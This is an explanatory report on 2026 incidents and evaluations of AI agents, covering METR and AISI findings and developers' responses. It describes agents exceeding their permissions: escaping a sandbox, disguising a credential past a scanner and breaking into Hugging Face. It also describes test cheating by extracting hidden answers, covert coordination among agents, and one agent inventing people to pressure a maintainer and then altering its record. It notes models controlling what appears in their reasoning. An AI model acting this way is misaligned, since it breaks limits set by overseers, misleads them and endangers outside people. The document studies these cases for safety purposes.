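*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) gave 15 models long tasks to complete on the command line. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 of 77 tasks, and only 16.8% of all scored runs passed. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to sustaining productive work and preserving progress. Benchmark builders choose tasks that current models often fail, so these pass rates don't represent agents' work in general. Still, the strongest models of late 2026 failed many long tasks even when nobody was trying to stop them.

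### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating complicated METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

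The model's estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR also trusts its tasks only for measurements up to 16 hours, so the highest value, 270 hours, doesn't show that the model can do that much human work, with or without cheating.

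Still, the difference is evidence that skill and misdirection can grow together. GPT-5.6 Sol used its skill to extract hidden source code and pass the test instead of doing the assigned work, much like the programming agent that wrote ten copies of an easy test. A more skilled agent can find more such shortcuts if its available actions allow them, which is often true of a coding agent and never true of a chess engine. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold can also affect how much a model cheats.

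More capable models don't always exceed their authorised scope more often. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether models do this when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its public version, and Astra did so in none. This is only one test, and it was run by the company that sells both models.

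Another, less comfortable interpretation is that models have learned to avoid detection. METR had written in June that this possibility could make it more worried if later models misbehaved much less. Models' written reasoning can help evaluators detect such behaviour, so it matters how much a model can do without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, on a different set of tasks. If that is roughly right, Astra probably couldn't work out a very long and complicated deception without leaving some of it in its written reasoning.

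### Longer tasks and real work

METR has since begun to replace the tasks that had become too easy for the strongest models. In November 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

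OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' work. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own*, reports these success rates:

| Length of task for a human | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks in the second row take about twice as long, so if agents failed at a constant rate over time, their success rates would be the square of the first row's values, or 5% in March and 21% later (own calculation). The agents did much better than that, as in METR's data. The same two explanations apply here, and a third is that researchers choose which long tasks to give an agent. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as models improved. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs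 to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents' horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks and that the gap is growing. The OpenAI figures support the first claim. They show agents succeeding on fewer than half of tasks lasting two to four hours, which implies a horizon of a few hours at most, while METR's estimates for models released months earlier are already longer. But the same figures also show rapid improvement on real work.

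### What the tests leave out

METR's original tasks have automatic scoring and clear instructions. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasises other differences from ordinary work, which Kwa and colleagues had already listed. No other agents interfere or compete, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

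These omissions limit what the horizons show about the carry-over premise. METR supplies the goal, so an agent never has to decide what to pursue, and its success on one task doesn't show whether it would pursue the same outcome on the next. Agents can also usually undo their mistakes and try again, which makes recovery look easier than it would be if they had damaged a customer's only copy of a file.

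Few of the tasks are very long, either, and longer tasks alone wouldn't fill the gap. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up and solve them separately. It wants tasks such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Such tasks test adaptability well, but the obstacles are faults in software. They don't test how an agent responds when someone withdraws its permissions or changes their mind about what they want halfway through.

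METR generally studies these questions separately from capability. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR tested it on five tasks to estimate its effect on AI research (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR, 2026). METR did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. Most evidence about how agents treat limits on their access has come from incidents outside such tests.

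## What AI agents did when given wider access, and how developers responded

In METR's tasks, agents faced few obstacles other than software faults. In the summer of 2026, agents ran into closed networks, rules about where they could act, and people who refused to cooperate. OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published accounts of what the agents did. These are weaker evidence than experiments, because nobody planned the comparisons and OpenAI was writing about its own products. But they describe how skilled agents responded to limits on their access, a subject the benchmarks mostly leave out.

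### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not captured.

In one evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's rules and tried to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, blocked the submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and published its result. OpenAI quickly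 closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

Earlier models gave up on that part of the job, so they stayed confined at least partly because they lacked skill or persistence, as the missing-skill premise predicts. But OpenAI had trained the new model for long tasks, so the episode doesn't show whether the difference came from greater ability or a trained habit of persisting.

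The goal of publishing came from one of two conflicting instructions. The model chose to follow that one and then overcame an obstacle to carrying it out. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Some of the unwanted behaviour may therefore have come from a weakness that further training could repair.

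In another case, which forgetfulness doesn't explain, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it. The model disguised a credential to get past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step in a series can look acceptable and the series can still produce a result that nobody would approve. MONA is designed to remove the reward for such sequences, whereas training on the final results of long tasks can reward them.

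### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. A week earlier, agents in one of its security evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier criticised Soares's argument, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

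The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block it from hacking. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, which ran about 95% of the agents that METR linked to the attack.

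OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

One agent with a large budget became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. The agents also agreed on ways to reserve shared files, veto risky steps and prove who had sent a message, but these rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead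 when none arrived.

METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the software that would grade their work. It looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and their written reasoning gave these motives, often several at once:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
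| Wider access to shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60 of the 100 cases, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and in about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. An AI model sorted the cases, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

The agents had little to gain from the scorer's secrets. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the data that each task required. A paper about the benchmark led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained the data, so they held it back and spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the data they had.

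Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of those went ahead anyway. METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another agent vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

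### What the agents were pursuing

Most of this activity served the assigned task, or at least a passing score on it. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others, which an agent concerned solely with its own score would not do. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. That could explain the behaviour, though METR did not investigate it. If the explanation is right, the agents applied cooperation learned in training to partners and a project that nobody had approved.

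Agents that ended their own runs for the group were plainly not trying to survive above all else. Several had concluded that they could no longer complete their own tasks. But two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in gaining wider access for general use. This resembles the behavior one would expect from the power-seeking theorem, except that the agents gathered options for a shared project and often placed little value on their own continued operation.

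The message board is some of the best evidence of consistency. Agents were already communicating through the same shared system in June. After a fault drew attention to their activity, OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July and wiped the messages. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had created two more boards, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. As a group, the agents returned to the same arrangement after a disturbance, as an optimizing system in Flint's sense would, although no agent had to remember the old board. Much of this failure was bias in the sense used for measuring errors, meaning that separate runs went wrong in the same way.

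METR has less evidence about how the agents would have responded to a determined attempt to stop them. Many of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, the agents that METR quotes noticed that they had lost access and either waited or told the board. One considered getting new credentials but decided to wait.

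The transcripts were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Some of the agents were copies of that model, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it about the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

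AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge that AISI set seven models on simulated networks. The agents did not need to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also disabled the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The table divides them by model (the last two rows of figures and all the percentages are this report's calculations from AISI's counts).

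| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with such actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 3% | 0% |

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent. The count of zero for the other models also doesn't rule out occasional misbehavior, since a model that misbehaved in 6% of runs would still have about a 7% chance of showing no incidents in 44 runs (own calculation).

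In the most serious sequence, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

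The conditions made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to succeed. But in other runs, an agent behaved the same way despite having what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

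Other tests suggest that smaller violations are widespread. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested on its security evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation also found models trying to compromise outside systems in July.

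### Does a more capable model overstep more often?

Whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the test. Astra did better in two of OpenAI's tests. It never exceeded its authorised scope in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, and it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

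In late September, AISI published a test in which Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an article by the technology site The Next Web, reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's filters against hacking.

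A higher rate of completed attacks can reflect skill as well as inclination. Suppose, for illustration, that both models attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and that Sol succeeds in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. They would then complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, even though Astra, the newer model, was no more inclined to overstep. That would still matter for the main question, because extra skill would have turned failed attempts into effects on the simulated world. However, AISI's summary refers to attack "activity", so Astra may also have made more attempts.

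OpenAI's results may reflect training against the particular kinds of violation it tests for, and that training may not carry over to AISI's simulated suppliers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its results are limited because a model may recognise that it is being tested. This could make models look safer in OpenAI's tests, where recognising a test of obedience gives them a reason to obey, and more dangerous in AISI's, where they may conclude that attacking a simulated network hurts nobody.

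*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement gave the favourable comparison but left out the outside evaluators' less favourable findings, which appear in the accompanying technical document. Future comparisons may also be harder to interpret. Investigators rely on an agent's written reasoning to work out its motives, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in that reasoning, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

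### Skill, access and the assigned task

One reading of these incidents is that skill and access turned task-solvers into systems that overcome obstacles in the world. The obstacles went beyond software faults. Agents got around a sandbox, a security scanner and another company's defences, and one tried to persuade a person to approve its code.

The formal argument about bounded search helps explain why this can happen to an agent and not to a chess engine, which can only choose from a fixed list of legal moves. An agent with a command line can take actions that open up further actions, including ones it reaches through weaknesses its developers haven't noticed. Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has a 0.5% chance of working (own figures). An agent that stops after 20 attempts escapes about 10% of the time, while one that makes 500 attempts in the same sandbox escapes about 92% of the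 time.

The other reading is that these systems remained task-solvers. Every sequence of actions in the reports began with an assigned task. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs (92%), the agents did nothing that AISI counted as unsanctioned. The limits that failed were also part of the test environments, which engineers can repair, rather than built into the models.

Nothing in the reports suggests that an agent carried a goal of its own from task to task, which Christiano thought warnings about AI required. Agents did leave notes and accounts that later agents used, but the later agents had similar tasks and their own reason to use them.

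The share of runs that stayed in bounds is weaker evidence. One run in AISI's test targeted real people, and a company that runs thousands of agents will often see rare behaviour. METR's investigation can't provide a comparable figure for the Hugging Face incident because it studied only agents that had used the message board. Those that were on the board when the attack began normally joined it.

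Blaming the test environment concedes a good deal to people who worry about these systems, because if the environment was the only effective limit, the models were not bounded searchers in the way that a chess engine is. AISI's agents stayed inside their sandbox, and although one got around some network restrictions on GitHub, they mainly exceeded their permissions. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed explicit instructions against deceiving people. Its agents, and those that joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising it as out of scope, had no dependable internal limit in these settings.

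Soares argued that AI systems that learn to persist through ordinary obstacles would also persist when people get in the way. The behavior of these agents partly supports this, because they often treated a missing permission much as they treated a missing file. It supports his claim about shutdown less, because the agents rarely faced a clear instruction from a person to stop. The agent whose colleague vetoed its email did stop, but that colleague was another AI system.

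### Widening access and pulling it back

OpenAI had given agents this much freedom because it wanted models that could work on open-ended problems for days, and AISI had done so because it wanted realistic tests. Businesses were also using agents more. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Branwen's economic argument predicts this trend.

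After the incidents, developers restricted access and then, in several cases, restored it. OpenAI suspended internal use of its long-horizon model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that can pause a session when the whole sequence of actions looks wrong. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model connected to its user's other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use.

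Larger pauses followed. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside security evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

At the start of September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organisations, and kept the strongest hacking functions from the general public. The added restrictions included stricter isolation and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, according to Campus Technology. These safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

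On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

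AISI now also requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default in this kind of test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. On 1 October, it published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

Domain restriction has not been a stable feature of these agents. A chess engine stays on the board without barriers, however strong it becomes, whereas keeping the agents of 2026 within bounds depended on barriers that developers had to strengthen as the agents became more skilled. AISI says that the risk of open internet access had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

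Limits trained into a model may need the same upkeep. In OpenAI's test, Astra never exceeded its authorised scope, but by the end of September the company had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters article, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.
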